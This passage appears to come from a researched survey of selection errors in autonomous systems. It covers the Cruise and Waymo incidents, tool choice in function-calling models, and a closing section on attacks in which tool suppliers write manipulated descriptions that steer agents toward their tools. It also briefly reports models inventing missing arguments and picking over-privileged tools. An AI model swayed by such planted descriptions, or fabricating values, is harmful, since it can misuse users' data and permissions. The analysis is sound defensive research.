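- **Where the impact was.** The options were front, rear, left side and right side.
- **How severe the impact was.** The software ranked collisions by how likely they were to injure someone.

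The second input was wrong. The software located an impact using the positions of the objects it had been tracking just beforehand. The pedestrian was so low and close that the car's body hid most of her from its lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light. The sensors detected only one raised leg, which stuck out toward the next lane. The software placed her beside the car, recorded a side impact and chose to pull over.

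The car had also repeatedly failed to recognize her as a pedestrian in the two seconds before impact. Exponent found that this did not affect the choice of response, because the software treated unidentified objects as vulnerable road users.

A second error then caused the car to move. The car was already in the outermost lane, where an outermost lane stop is supposed to end, but its map mislabeled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the spot and the car drove on. Cruise's blog post about the findings describes the map error as a contributing factor, not a leading cause. By Exponent's account, however, correcting either error would apparently have kept the car still. The car would have made an emergency stop if the software had located the impact correctly, and a correct map would have shown that it was already where the pullover was meant to take it.

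Cruise recalled all 950 copies of the software and updated the Collision Detection Subsystem. The company reported that the updated software would have kept the car still on October 2. The recall lists no change to the pullover, which had moved the car as intended. Changing the selector also makes more sense than correcting the map, which would remove the danger only on streets where someone had found an error.

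Cruise estimated from past driving data and simulations that this fault could cause a repeat collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles. At those rates, the chance of at least one such collision in five million miles is between 5% and 39%, so ordinary driving would probably not have revealed the fault earlier.

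### Failures that a better selector would not have fixed

So far this looks like a clear selection error, but Koopman's analysis shows that this explains only the dragging.

Before the collision, the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because its software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. She was, but Koopman argues that speeding up left the car less time to react to a surprise. The predicted paths of the pedestrian and the Nissan then showed a possible collision almost two seconds before it happened. The software checked whether either path would cross the car's own, but did not account for what would happen if the pedestrian and the Nissan collided.

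The car also braked late. It lost track of the pedestrian about a second after the Nissan hit her and then detected her only intermittently. It sped up from 18.4 to 19.1 mph between the time she landed in its lane and the time it sent the command to brake. Koopman concludes that the car could have avoided her completely by braking as soon as she entered the lane.

Exponent's calculation barely supports this conclusion. The latest moment for braking was 0.78 seconds before impact, exactly when she landed, which leaves no time for the software to detect her. Koopman's more modest claim, that braking sooner could have made the impact less severe, is easier to defend. Exponent agrees with it but did not calculate how much less severe the impact would have been.

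Finally, the car moved before anyone could assess the scene. Just 0.05 seconds after stopping, it started to pull over, before remote staff had connected. Koopman argues that a car should wait for remote staff after a collision like this one. That rule would have prevented the dragging even though the car had the wrong impact location and the wrong map. Koopman suggests that Cruise's designers may have wanted to avoid such waits because the company had been heavily criticized when its stranded cars blocked traffic.

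A perfect selector would therefore have prevented the dragging but not the first impact. When Exponent compared the car with human drivers, it similarly found that a reasonable driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too, but that an alert driver would not have driven on without checking what had happened.

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had investigated whether Cruise's cars were careful enough around pedestrians. According to its *ODI Resume* (2025), NHTSA closed the case because the recall addressed the cars' behavior after a collision and Cruise had gone out of business. The agency noted that in all five collisions between Cruise cars and pedestrians, the car had tried to avoid the person. It did not determine whether the cars could have acted sooner.

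### When the selector receives a false description

It is debatable whether a selector has made a mistake if it chose correctly for the situation described to it. Staying put would have worked better in the actual Cruise scene, but the selector followed its rule for the inputs it received, and pulling over is a reasonable response to a minor side impact. An engineer who treated this as a selection error and forbade pullovers after side impacts would have left more cars standing in traffic without making the software any better at locating an impact.

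The answer also depends on which parts of the software count as the selector. In Cruise's software, the same subsystem located the impact and chose the response. If the whole subsystem counts, the selector itself produced the false description, but if only the final rule counts, the fault came from an earlier component.

A good rule should allow for the chance that its inputs are wrong. If dragging a person is, say, 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane until remote staff have checked the scene, then pulling over is better only when the chance that someone is under the car is below 1 in 10,000. A selector that acts only on the most likely impact location would pull over even with a 40% chance that the impact was at the front.

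The car's data gave good reasons for doubt. The car had been tracking a pedestrian, then lost track of her after another car hit her a few feet away. It had just struck something it classified as a vulnerable road user, and one of its cameras showed her legs throughout. Cruise redacted too much of the report for readers to tell whether the rule accounted for such doubt. If it didn't, the selector was also faulty, in addition to the description being false.

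Koopman proposes that after a collision, a car should locate every vulnerable road user, including anyone underneath it, before it moves. This resembles the readiness condition that Rui and colleagues proposed for household robots. With such a condition, misidentifying where the impact occurred would no longer be enough to make the car start a pullover.

### Waymo's cars in the blackout

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo reports in its blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

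Sometimes, however, a car asked remote staff to confirm that it could proceed, then waited until somebody answered. These workers advise the car but do not take control of it (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025).

Waymo (2026) gave California's regulators a more detailed account. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. They had few problems at first. At about 3 p.m., Waymo began returning cars to the depot because of power cuts at its own facilities. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal and replies slowed. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back.

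The cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes this as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but only 829 cars were in the area, so some must have stopped more than once. Waymo says that not all of these stops were at dark signals, and that some had ordinary causes such as heavy traffic. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and after the rest, somebody had to retrieve it.

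Some of the stops had serious consequences. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving self-driving cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked firefighters on their way to a fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold.

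The cause was unclear at first. Experts told Axios that they suspected a loss of cellular service. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, considered this and two other possibilities: the cars might have rejected the advice they received, or the company might have mishandled a flood of requests. Waymo's account supports the last possibility, which also fits the timing, since the cars had coped with dark signals for several hours before the requests surged. But the account comes from the company itself, and its published figures do not separate stops caused by slow replies from those caused by traffic.

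Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure". However, the software's rule for when to ask for help was part of the problem, because it created more requests than the staff could answer.

### A fallback that every car shares

Slightly more demand than staff can handle can create a long wait. Waymo has not given its request rates, but if, for example, 25 requests arrived each minute and staff could answer 20, the queue would grow by five requests a minute.

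| Time since the surge began | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 40 | 2 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 100 | 5 minutes |
| 1 hour | 300 | 15 minutes |

After eight minutes, every new request leads to a stop long enough to count in the regulators' statistics. If demand falls to 15 requests a minute after an hour, the staff still need another hour to clear the queue. In San Francisco, reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. A lingering queue could explain this, although cars returning to the depot were also still meeting dark traffic signals.

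A real queue could grow faster than this one. Smith observed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. If staff answered requests in order of arrival, they could spend time on cars that cannot move yet.

In a behavior tree, a Fallback node usually switches to another skill that the robot can run by itself. Waymo's cars instead relied on a shared pool of remote assistants, which The Voice of San Francisco reports numbers about 70. A blackout makes many cars uncertain at once, so this fallback becomes slowest when the most cars need it. Asking an assistant is a sensible choice for a single uncertain car, and a test with one car would not reveal the problem. Adding cars without adding assistants makes the delays worse, even if each car drives as well as before.

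The car also had no limit on how long it would wait for a person to reply. A limit would have helped only if the car had a safe next step, such as leaving the intersection or crossing it as a four-way stop. Smith questions whether a car that pauses in a live lane while it waits has reached a minimal risk condition, and wants the standard to set a minimum requirement for that condition.

A waiting car made a selection error if it could have crossed safely. If the remote worker would have warned it about a real danger, the car was right to ask, and the failure was the slow reply. Waymo points out that without an expert review of each stop, nobody can always be certain that the car needed help.

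The blackout also shows a limit to Koopman's advice to wait for remote staff after a collision. A car that has hit a pedestrian could reasonably wait, because moving too soon can be disastrous and such collisions are rare enough that they are unlikely to create a queue by themselves. At a dark signal, a car could reasonably proceed, since uncertainty there is common during a blackout and every waiting car adds to the congestion. But if both kinds of request go to the same staff, a blackout could delay help for a car that has hit someone, unless urgent requests go first.

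### The repair and later events

Waymo's main fix is that it can now mark a region as having a blackout and send that information to its cars. Waymo's Chinmay Jain explains in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) that a car in such a region no longer needs to contact remote staff at a dark traffic light. An alert also warns the company when requests about dark signals suddenly increase.

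In the hypothetical queue, avoiding just over a fifth of the requests would keep the backlog from growing. An early alert would also help, because a company that reacts after ten minutes has 50 requests to clear instead of 300. But a car that doesn't send a request loses a second opinion in an unusual situation. How much this matters depends on how often remote staff used to tell a car not to cross, and Waymo gave regulators no figure for that.

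In *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), staff at the California Public Utilities Commission approved an expansion of Waymo's service after asking how the company protects riders during major disruptions, but they did not determine what had gone wrong in the blackout. San Diego's transit agency had cited the blackout in objecting that stalled Waymos could block its buses and trolleys. The staff ruled that this objection was outside their review, which covered only the passenger safety plan, and that the Department of Motor Vehicles was responsible for safe driving on public roads.

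Waymo's cars got stuck again the following summer, and here too, waiting used up something they needed in order to recover. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) describes cars that idled in Fourth of July gridlock until their batteries ran out, then blocked traffic for hours.

In November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars for two other faults. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. A car that moves off despite an officer's signal may have misread the signal or chosen the wrong response to it, so the behavior alone doesn't show which component failed. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) attributes many of the company's problems to new situations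 that the cars have no script for. If that is right, some of these failures come from missing skills, which a better selector would not fix.

### Which parts were learned

These cars combine learned components with engineered rules, and the companies disclose only some of the details.

| Component | What the companies have disclosed |
|---|---|
| Cruise: predicting how people and cars will move | Learned, using a deep-learning model |
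| Cruise: detecting a collision | Engineered at least in part, with a threshold that varies with the sensor data |
| Cruise: locating the impact and choosing a response | Engineers defined the categories and responses; whether any part was learned is unknown |
| Waymo: treating dark signals as four-way stops | Engineers specified the behavior; how the software produces it is unknown |
| Waymo: asking for confirmation | The company set the policy; what triggers a particular request is unknown |
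| Waymo: answering requests | Human staff |
| Waymo: marking a blackout region | Engineered after the incident |

Cruise's prediction model is the clearest example of a learned component in the two incidents. It contributed to the car's speed before the collision but did not select the pullover. Neither company's account shows that a learned selector made the choice that failed.

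## Tool selection in function-calling language models

The selector in a function-calling language model is clearly learned, because the model that reads the user's request also writes the name of the tool to call. The tools are ordinary programs, such as a weather service or a database query.

### From a request to a call

A call usually goes as follows:

1. The program that runs the model lists the available tools in the model's prompt. Each entry has a name, a plain-language description and the parameters that the tool accepts.
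2. The model reads the list and the request, then generates a call one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It writes the tool's name first and then the arguments.
3. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the prompt.
4. The model answers the user or makes another call.

A function-calling model chooses a tool by predicting the next few tokens, and it has little to base the choice on besides the tools' names and descriptions.

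Lists of tool descriptions can get very long. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites a setup in which 58 tools took up about 55,000 tokens. With hundreds or thousands of tools, the program usually searches first. It converts the request and each tool description into numbers that represent their meaning, then shows the model only the closest matches. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), working systems typically use a search to narrow the list and have the model make the final choice.

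### Five kinds of error

Suppose a user asks for a five-day forecast for Mumbai, and the right tool is called "get_forecast".

| Error | Example | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The search never finds the right tool | The model's list contains only "get_current_weather" | Selection error by the search; the model itself has no good choice |
| The model picks a similar tool | It calls "get_current_weather" although "get_forecast" is on the list | Selection error |
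| The model names a tool that doesn't exist | It calls "forecast_5_day" | Selection error, or a good choice with the wrong name |
| The model calls a tool when none fits | The user asks how wet the garden soil is, and the model calls "get_forecast" | Coverage gap, plus a failure to decline |
| The right tool gets the wrong arguments | It calls "get_forecast" for Delhi | Outside selection |

Wrong arguments are the only failure that is clearly not a selection error, since a different tool would not have helped. The tool correctly returned the forecast for Delhi. The model both chose the tool and wrote the arguments, and only the arguments were wrong. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers, reports that when a request leaves out a required value, models tend to make one up instead of asking the user.

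### When the search misses the right tool

*Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 830 questions about databases and a library of 4,450 functions, which the agents could find only through a search tool. Every question had at least two solutions, one using a single function and another using a chain of functions. In one of the two conditions compared, the researchers disabled the first suitable function the agent called, so it had to find another solution. This reduced accuracy from 71.4% to 41.1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 60.5% to 38.4% for GPT-4o.

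They then sorted the failures of five models by cause:

| Cause | Share of failures, depending on the model |
|---|---|
| The right function never appeared in the search results | 53–66% |
| It appeared, but the agent never used it | 12–26% |
| The agent used only part of a chain, or used it in the wrong order | 7–14% |
| The agent tried the right function but gave up on using it correctly | 6–14% |

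These figures apparently come from the runs with a disabled function, since Gemini's 489 failures are 58.9% of the 830 questions, which matches its 41.1% accuracy in those runs. So although search seems to be the main weakness, many of the search failures may be failures to look for a second solution after the first one broke.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues removed the need to search by putting all the necessary functions in the prompt, along with others that the question did not need. Gemini still failed 211 questions with three functions in the prompt and 510 with 81, slightly more than when it had to search all 4,450. Cases where it never used a correct function that was in the prompt rose from about 69 to 280. With a long list, a perfect search would mostly have replaced search failures with bad choices by the model.

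Shi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *SING*, use a more direct form of oracle substitution. They collected 7,471 tools from 779 servers, which are programs that each provide a group of related tools. On the MCP-Atlas benchmark, an agent passed 65.2% of tasks when the researchers gave it the correct server, but only 40.2% when it searched the whole library with their best method. On MCP-Universe, however, the agent passed more tasks with the search (45.1%) than with the correct server (40.3%). One likely reason is that the search could find useful tools on servers that the benchmark did not list as correct.

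Showing the model fewer tools removes distracting ones but sometimes removes the right one too, so it can help or hurt. In *TRACER* (2026), GPT-5.4's tool-selection accuracy was 4.7 percentage points higher when it saw five retrieved tools instead of all 128. On a set of banking tasks, though, the full list beat every version of retrieval by at least 3.4 points for GPT-5.4 and 2.1 for Grok-4.

Search scores should also be compared with chance. If four of 58 tools suit a task, a search that returned 20 tools at random would include at least one of the four 83% of the time. Finding the right tool is much harder in a large library. In *ToolSearcher* (2026), a basic search method using a small model scored 0.50 with 4,000 tools and 0.42 with 8,000, where 1 means finding every right tool and no wrong ones.

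### Library size and similar skills

A model can also do badly when every tool is in its prompt. Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini libraries of 5 to 200 invented skills and asked which one fit a request. Each skill was a short description with instructions. Accuracy stayed above 90% with up to 20 skills, then fell to about 20% with 200. Li fitted the results with the formula

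accuracy ≈ α / (1 + (n/κ)^γ)

where n is the number of skills, α is the accuracy with a small library, κ is the size at which accuracy has fallen by half, and γ sets how steeply it falls. The value of κ was 92 for GPT-4o-mini and 84 for GPT-4o.

Li describes the result as a phase transition, in which accuracy holds steady up to a critical number of skills and then drops sharply. The fitted curves fall more gradually, with the steepest decline at roughly 30 to 40 skills.

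Models may have confused skills within the same category, which would be a simpler explanation for Li's results than a limit on library size. The full set of 200 skills had five in each of 40 categories, and the smaller libraries were random samples from it, so a larger library contained more skills from the same category as the right one. The last column below shows how accurate a model would be if it always found the right category and then picked a skill within it at random.

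| Skills in the library | Li's fitted curves | Right category, random skill within it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 87–91% | 83% |
| 50 | 66–73% | 61% |
| 100 | 41–45% | 39% |
| 200 | 20% | 20% |

The two columns are close, so similar skills alone could account for nearly all of the decline. This doesn't prove that the models chose this way.

Li tested the effect of similar skills. When the library had none, both models chose correctly every time, even with 20 skills to choose from. Adding one similar skill for each original, such as "compute the average" beside "calculate the sum", reduced accuracy by 7% to 30%. Adding two reduced it by 17% to 63%. With ten groups of three similar skills, GPT-4o-mini scored 37%, hardly better than picking at random within the right group. The length of a skill's instructions made no clear difference.

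Other studies also suggest that what a library contains matters more than how many items it has. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) cites earlier work in which accuracy fell as catalogs grew or as researchers added similar tools. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026), Patel, Sen and colleagues added unrelated tools to the prompt until it contained 128 tools, and accuracy fell by only 2.3% on average. In *JTPRO* (2026), GPT-4o-mini chose the right tool 64% of the time with 500 tools available, more than three times its accuracy with 200 skills in Li's test.

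One remedy is hierarchical routing, in which the model first picks a group and then a skill within that group. For libraries of 60 to 120 skills, this raised accuracy from about 45% to 83–85% for GPT-4o-mini, and from about 63% to 72% for GPT-4o. However, the groups contained near-synonyms such as "Calculate Sum", "Compute Total" and "Sum Numbers", and only one counted as correct. Some of the errors routing prevented may have been harmless, because any of the three would presumably have added the numbers.

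### Attention on the right tool, but a call to the wrong one

A model might call the wrong tool because it overlooks the right one in a crowded prompt. Shiyang Chen (2026), in *Looking Is Not Picking*, tested this explanation by measuring attention, the weights that set how much each earlier token contributes to what the model generates next. (This is a different Chen from the author of the study of routing oracles.)

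Chen tested three open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on 300 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a widely used test of tool use. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* that it checks the structure of each call, so it can cover thousands of functions without running them all. In each trial, Chen took the model's choice to be the function whose name it gave the highest probability. The models chose wrongly in 198 of 900 trials.

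In 80% of these failures, the model attended more to the right function's definition than to any other, compared with 21% expected by chance. In about 90%, it attended more to the right function than to the one it picked.

Chen then tried to repair the choices, either by editing the prompt or by changing the calculation inside the network.

| Intervention | Failures recovered | Successes broken | Overall accuracy |
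|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 78.0% |
| List the right function first | 18.2% | 5.1% | 78.0% |
| List the right function twice | 16.7% | 4.1% | 78.4% |
| Raise the output score of its name | 59.1% | 0% | 91.0% |
| Increase attention to its definition | 90.9% | 2.7% | 95.9% |
| Steer internal activations toward it | 90.9% | 1.9% | 96.6% |

Listing the right function first recovered 36 failures but broke 36 successes, so accuracy did not change. Chen reports that no prompt edit recovered more than 23% of failures, while the internal interventions recovered 59% to 91%. Chen concludes that the failure occurs at the readout, the late stage where the network turns its internal representation into an output. In a separate test, increasing attention only in the last quarter of the layers worked better than increasing it in all of them, and increasing it in the early layers made results worse.

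Like the robot that kept fetching the old bowl, the model had the necessary information in its input and attended to it, but did not act on it.

The evidence for a fault at the readout is weaker than the recovery rates suggest, because the strongest interventions used the right answer. The attention change is also very large, adding 8 to the scores that determine attention, which multiplies the right definition's weight by about 3,000 before the weights are rescaled. When Chen pushed attention toward a wrong function instead, the right function's probability fell to 2%. These results show that changing the late layers can control the choice, but the original error may have occurred elsewhere. The prompt edits also used the right answer, but only as a weak hint. A fairer comparison would include a prompt that named the function to call.

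Chen also points out that the attention and activation interventions mostly recovered the same failures. Of the failures that at least one intervention recovered, 87% were recovered by both. Two independent methods that each recovered 91% of failures would overlap on about 83%, so the agreement is only slightly more than chance.

The same models named the right function 92.9% of the time when they wrote their calls freely, compared with 78.0% under the scoring procedure. Most of the 198 failures therefore came from that procedure and might not occur in normal use.

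A version of the repair that did not use the right answer had mixed results. When a model's top choices were close, this version picked the one with the most attention, which raised function-naming accuracy from 78.0% to 89.9%. But it made complete calls worse, because forcing the model to start with a particular name led to more mistakes in the arguments. Suggesting the name in a one-line hint instead improved complete calls by 1.8 points, which could be chance. In multi-step airline tasks, the repair reduced accuracy by 27 points.

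The main experiment used small models. The attention intervention also worked on models with up to 32 billion parameters, but it requires access to a model's internal calculations. Outside researchers cannot repeat it on the leading closed models, so it is unknown whether those models' remaining errors have the same cause.

### Invented tools and requests that no tool fits

Small models often call a tool that isn't on the list. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, suggest that these models fall back on names common in their training data. To test this, they renamed each tool by giving the model its description, asking for a name 32 times, and choosing the name with the most close variants among the answers. A program then translated the new names back into the originals.

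Calls to nonexistent tools fell by 80%. On one benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B's tool-selection accuracy rose from 58.1% to 68.6%. This supports the idea that in some of these errors, the model had chosen a suitable tool but used the wrong name for it. A program can also prevent invented names by allowing only those on the list, but a model that has misunderstood the request will then call a real tool that doesn't fit.

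Lee and colleagues also tested models on cases where no available tool was suitable and the right response was to say so. Gemini 2.5 Flash did this in 89.2% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 84.3% and GPT-4.1-mini in 76.3%. Qwen2.5-3B, which has only 3 billion parameters, scored 83.6%, although it was much worse than the other three at telling similar tools apart. A model that never called a tool would score 100% on this test, so the test is informative only alongside one where a tool does fit.

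### Canary tools

A tool-selection score doesn't show what kind of mistake a model made. In *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) planted imitation tools, called canaries, among 12 real ones, each imitation wrong in one specific way. They ran eight models on 120 tasks, with the tools in three different orders.

The table shows how often a model called at least one canary of each type when that type was present.

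| Canary | What is wrong with it | Average of six hosted models | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability mirage | Claims impressive powers that the task doesn't need | 21.6% | 19.7% |
| Prerequisite blindness | Needs a login that its description doesn't mention | 9.4% | 20.9% |
| Granularity trap | Works for only one special case, such as one city | 2.7% | 10.6% |
| Semantic decoy | Returns old, stored data | 2.1% | 14.4% |
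| Temporal decoy | Carries an outdated year or version | 0.9% | 25.5% |
| Parameter trap | Requires a key that the agent doesn't have | 0.8% | 24.5% |

The hosted models avoided most canaries whose faults were visible in their descriptions, but they often preferred a tool that sounded more powerful. For example, when asked to convert 5 miles to kilometers, GPT-4.1 called "advanced_convert_units" instead of "convert_units". Replacing exaggerated claims and other telltale phrases with subtler wording hardly changed the results for the strongest models, so these models were not just spotting suspicious phrases.

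The average share of calls that went to canaries ranged from 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 37.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. More expensive models were not always better. Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-4.1, at 31.1%, was worse than one of the two small models.

Agents can sometimes recover from a bad choice because they see the tool's result. Opus 4.8 called a canary in only 11 tasks and switched to a correct tool in 82% of them. Llama called one in 162 tasks and switched in 18%. Across all models, runs that recovered succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 16% for runs that didn't. Recovery probably explains only part of this difference, since some tasks may make both recovery and success easier.

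An agent can call a canary and still complete the task. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both completed 61% of tasks, although the share of calls that went to canaries was about six times as large for GPT-4.1. The judge, another language model, graded the outcome regardless of which tools the agent had used. If "advanced_convert_units" converts miles correctly, choosing it is a questionable preference but not a selection error.

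### Results for newer models

Newer models have overtaken some of those used in these experiments. In *JTPRO*, GPT-5 chose the right tool 73.0% of the time with 500 tools and 67.7% with 1,000, so Li's figure of 20% with 200 skills is not a general limit. Rewriting the prompt and tool descriptions raised GPT-5's accuracy with 1,000 tools to 78.7%. Canary rates of around 30% are also out of date for the best models. The failure shares in *Hell or High Water* come from an older generation of models too, and Wang and colleagues did not test reasoning models in detail.

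Progress is harder to see on the Berkeley leaderboard. Patel and colleagues tested 14 models released up to July 2026 on 309 of its tasks. The models wrote their function calls either in JSON, the usual structured text format, or as a short Python program.

| Model | JSON calls | Calls in Python |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.9% | 55.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8% | 84.8% |
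| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.2% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 73.5% | 84.1% |

With JSON calls, no newer model clearly beats GPT-4o, since the margins of error are about four to five points. Tool selection may still have improved since 2024. The score measures more than selection, because every argument must match a reference answer as well as the function name. Two of the GPT-5.6 models also gained 10.6 points when only the format of the calls changed, which suggests that many of their JSON failures did not come from misunderstanding what the tools do.

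These tasks are also mostly simple. Albayaydh and colleagues report real progress in choosing a tool for a single request, and Patil and colleagues found that leading models already excelled at such calls in 2025. Both groups say long tasks are harder because an agent has to remember earlier results and decide what to do next.

### When a "wrong" tool still completes the task

Exact-match scoring counts a choice as correct only if it matches the reference answer, so it can reject a valid choice when several tools do the same job. *Tool Retrievers Are Underestimated* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for historical events on a particular date. Five tools in the library could answer it, but the benchmark accepted only one. A system that picked among the five at random would complete the task every time but score 20% on average.

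One study divided 7,360 requests into parts that each needed one tool, then used language models to look for equivalent tools. It found at least one equivalent for 67.9% of the parts. Accepting any valid combination of tools raised the scores of eight search systems by 5 to 7 points on average.

Counting equivalent tools as correct also reduced the measured gain from additional training for one search system from 7.2 points to 3.8. Part of the original gain came from learning which of several interchangeable tools the benchmark marked as correct. Language models judged which tools were equivalent, so some of the new answers may also be wrong. *ETOM* (2025) uses a similar method but adds human checks.

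Exact matching can also reject a valid sequence of calls. *Forethought* (2026) describes an agent that posted the correct tweet but lost credit because it had first made a harmless status check. Another agent needed a single support ticket and got it by retrieving all of the user's tickets.

Scoring only the outcome misses needless risk, because an agent can complete a task with a tool that has more access than it needs, such as reading a file with a tool that can also delete files. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) measured how often models chose such tools. The rate was 1.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 5.7% for GPT-5.2 and 38.4% for Qwen3.5-397B.

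Adding each tool's level of access and cost to its description cut the error rate by 19.3 points for Qwen3.5 and 3.3 points for GPT-5.2. About half of these errors therefore came from missing information that the people writing the descriptions can add. However, an attacker who can edit a description can also use it to steer the model's choice of tool.

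## Attacks that steer which tool an agent picks

Suppliers usually write their own tools' names and descriptions, so they can win more calls by changing the text without improving the tool. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to tool servers. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that one public directory lists more than 20,000 such tools. The model doesn't see a tool's code. After a call, it sees only the message the tool returns, which may leave out much of what the tool did.

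Ordinary advertising can change which tool an agent picks. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, had two small models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, choose between pairs of tools. Adding praise with no checkable claim raised a tool's share of the choices by about 43 percentage points. A verifiable specification helped about as much as a single superlative. When the two listings were identical, the first tool's share was 72 points higher than the second's.

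If both tools work equally well, this bias does the user little harm, though it takes business from a competitor. But Wang also tested praise for tools that could not do the job. The models never chose a tool that covered the wrong region or language. When the problem was a numeric limit, such as a 5 MB maximum for a 300 MB file, praise raised GPT-5.4-nano's share of wrong choices from 16% to 51%.

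### What the attacker controls

Hu and colleagues point out that a harmful tool attack works only if a user installs the tool, the agent selects it, and its code does damage. Attacks on tool choice concern only the selection step. A supplier might bias the choice to collect more fees for a legitimate tool, and an agent might choose a harmful tool without any manipulation. A tool usually runs with the agent's permissions, so it may be able to read files and passwords that have nothing to do with the task. Better selection makes the agent less likely to call a harmful tool, while tighter permissions limit the damage if it does.

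Three studies measured how far a supplier can bias the choice. In all three, the attacker controls the text of its own tool's listing and cannot alter the model, the user's request or anyone else's tools. They differ in what the attacker knows:

- ToolHijacker, from Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, assumes that the attacker cannot see the agent's model, search system, tool library or users' requests.
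- Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ToolTweak*, assume a legitimate supplier who can see competitors' listings, usage statistics and a sample of requests.
- Dai, Sun and Tao (2026), in *Spoofing the Toolbox*, again hide the agent from the attacker, who also wants the description to look ordinary to people and security scanners.

### How often the planted tool won

The attack success rates are hard to compare without knowing how often the agent would have chosen the attacker's tool without the attack. Only the ToolTweak study measured this baseline directly. The other two baselines below are estimates that assume the agent would choose each suitable tool equally often.

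| Attack | Models tested | Tools the model saw | Share without manipulation | Share with manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolHijacker | 8, including GPT-4o | 5, from a library of 199 or 9,650 | About 20% in the smaller library | 70–100% |
| ToolTweak | 6, including DeepSeek Chat | 5 equivalent tools | 19–20% | 34–82% |
| Natural-looking descriptions | 5, including GPT-5 | 10 or 20, usually with one real match | About 41–47% | 73–92% |

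Without an attack, the models in the ToolHijacker study chose a suitable tool for 87% to 100% of requests. When one entry was planted in the library, GPT-4o chose it 96% of the time in the smaller library and 85% in the larger one, using the version of the attack that worked better on it. The search step rarely filtered out the planted tool, which reached the five-tool shortlist for at least 95% of requests even among 9,650 other tools.

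ToolTweak's effect varied much more between models. The target tool's share rose from 20% to 82% for DeepSeek Chat, but only from 20% to 34% for Llama 3.1 8B. The final shares are somewhat too high because each is the best result from up to ten rounds (the optimizer's curse). If a tool's true share stayed at 20%, the best of ten independent measurements, each on 100 requests, would average about 26%. The attack also did worse than a fixed promotional passage on five of the six models, so a supplier may not need a sophisticated method if nobody filters the listings.

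The natural-looking descriptions in Dai and colleagues' study won an average of 82% of choices on four models that the attacker had not used to prepare the descriptions, compared with 68% for ToolHijacker in the same tests. GPT-5 chose the planted tool from a list of ten at least 90% of the time, although it chose the right tool 91% to 93% of the time without an attack. The clearest evidence of manipulation comes from a test with three real tools that suited the request. The planted tool got 76% of the choices, whereas an even split would have given it 25%.

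ToolTweak's attack transferred less evenly between models. DeepSeek Chat chose the manipulated tool about 60% of the time, regardless of which model had written the tool's description. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Llama typically chose it 20% to 40% of the time. Choosing at random would give 20%.

Newer models have a related weakness. In *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026) gave agents one tool from the intended supplier and one from an attacker. When the attacker's tool had the same name and description and accepted the same kind of input, GPT-5.4, Qwen3.7 Max and DeepSeek V3 chose it in all 50 trials. The descriptions were identical, so wording alone cannot explain the choice. The order of the list or a small difference in the listings may have determined it. Claude Sonnet 5 chose the attacker's tool in 6% of trials and asked the user for clarification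 in the other 94%. Asking is safer than guessing, but the user still needs a reliable way to tell the suppliers apart.

### Why filters miss natural-looking text

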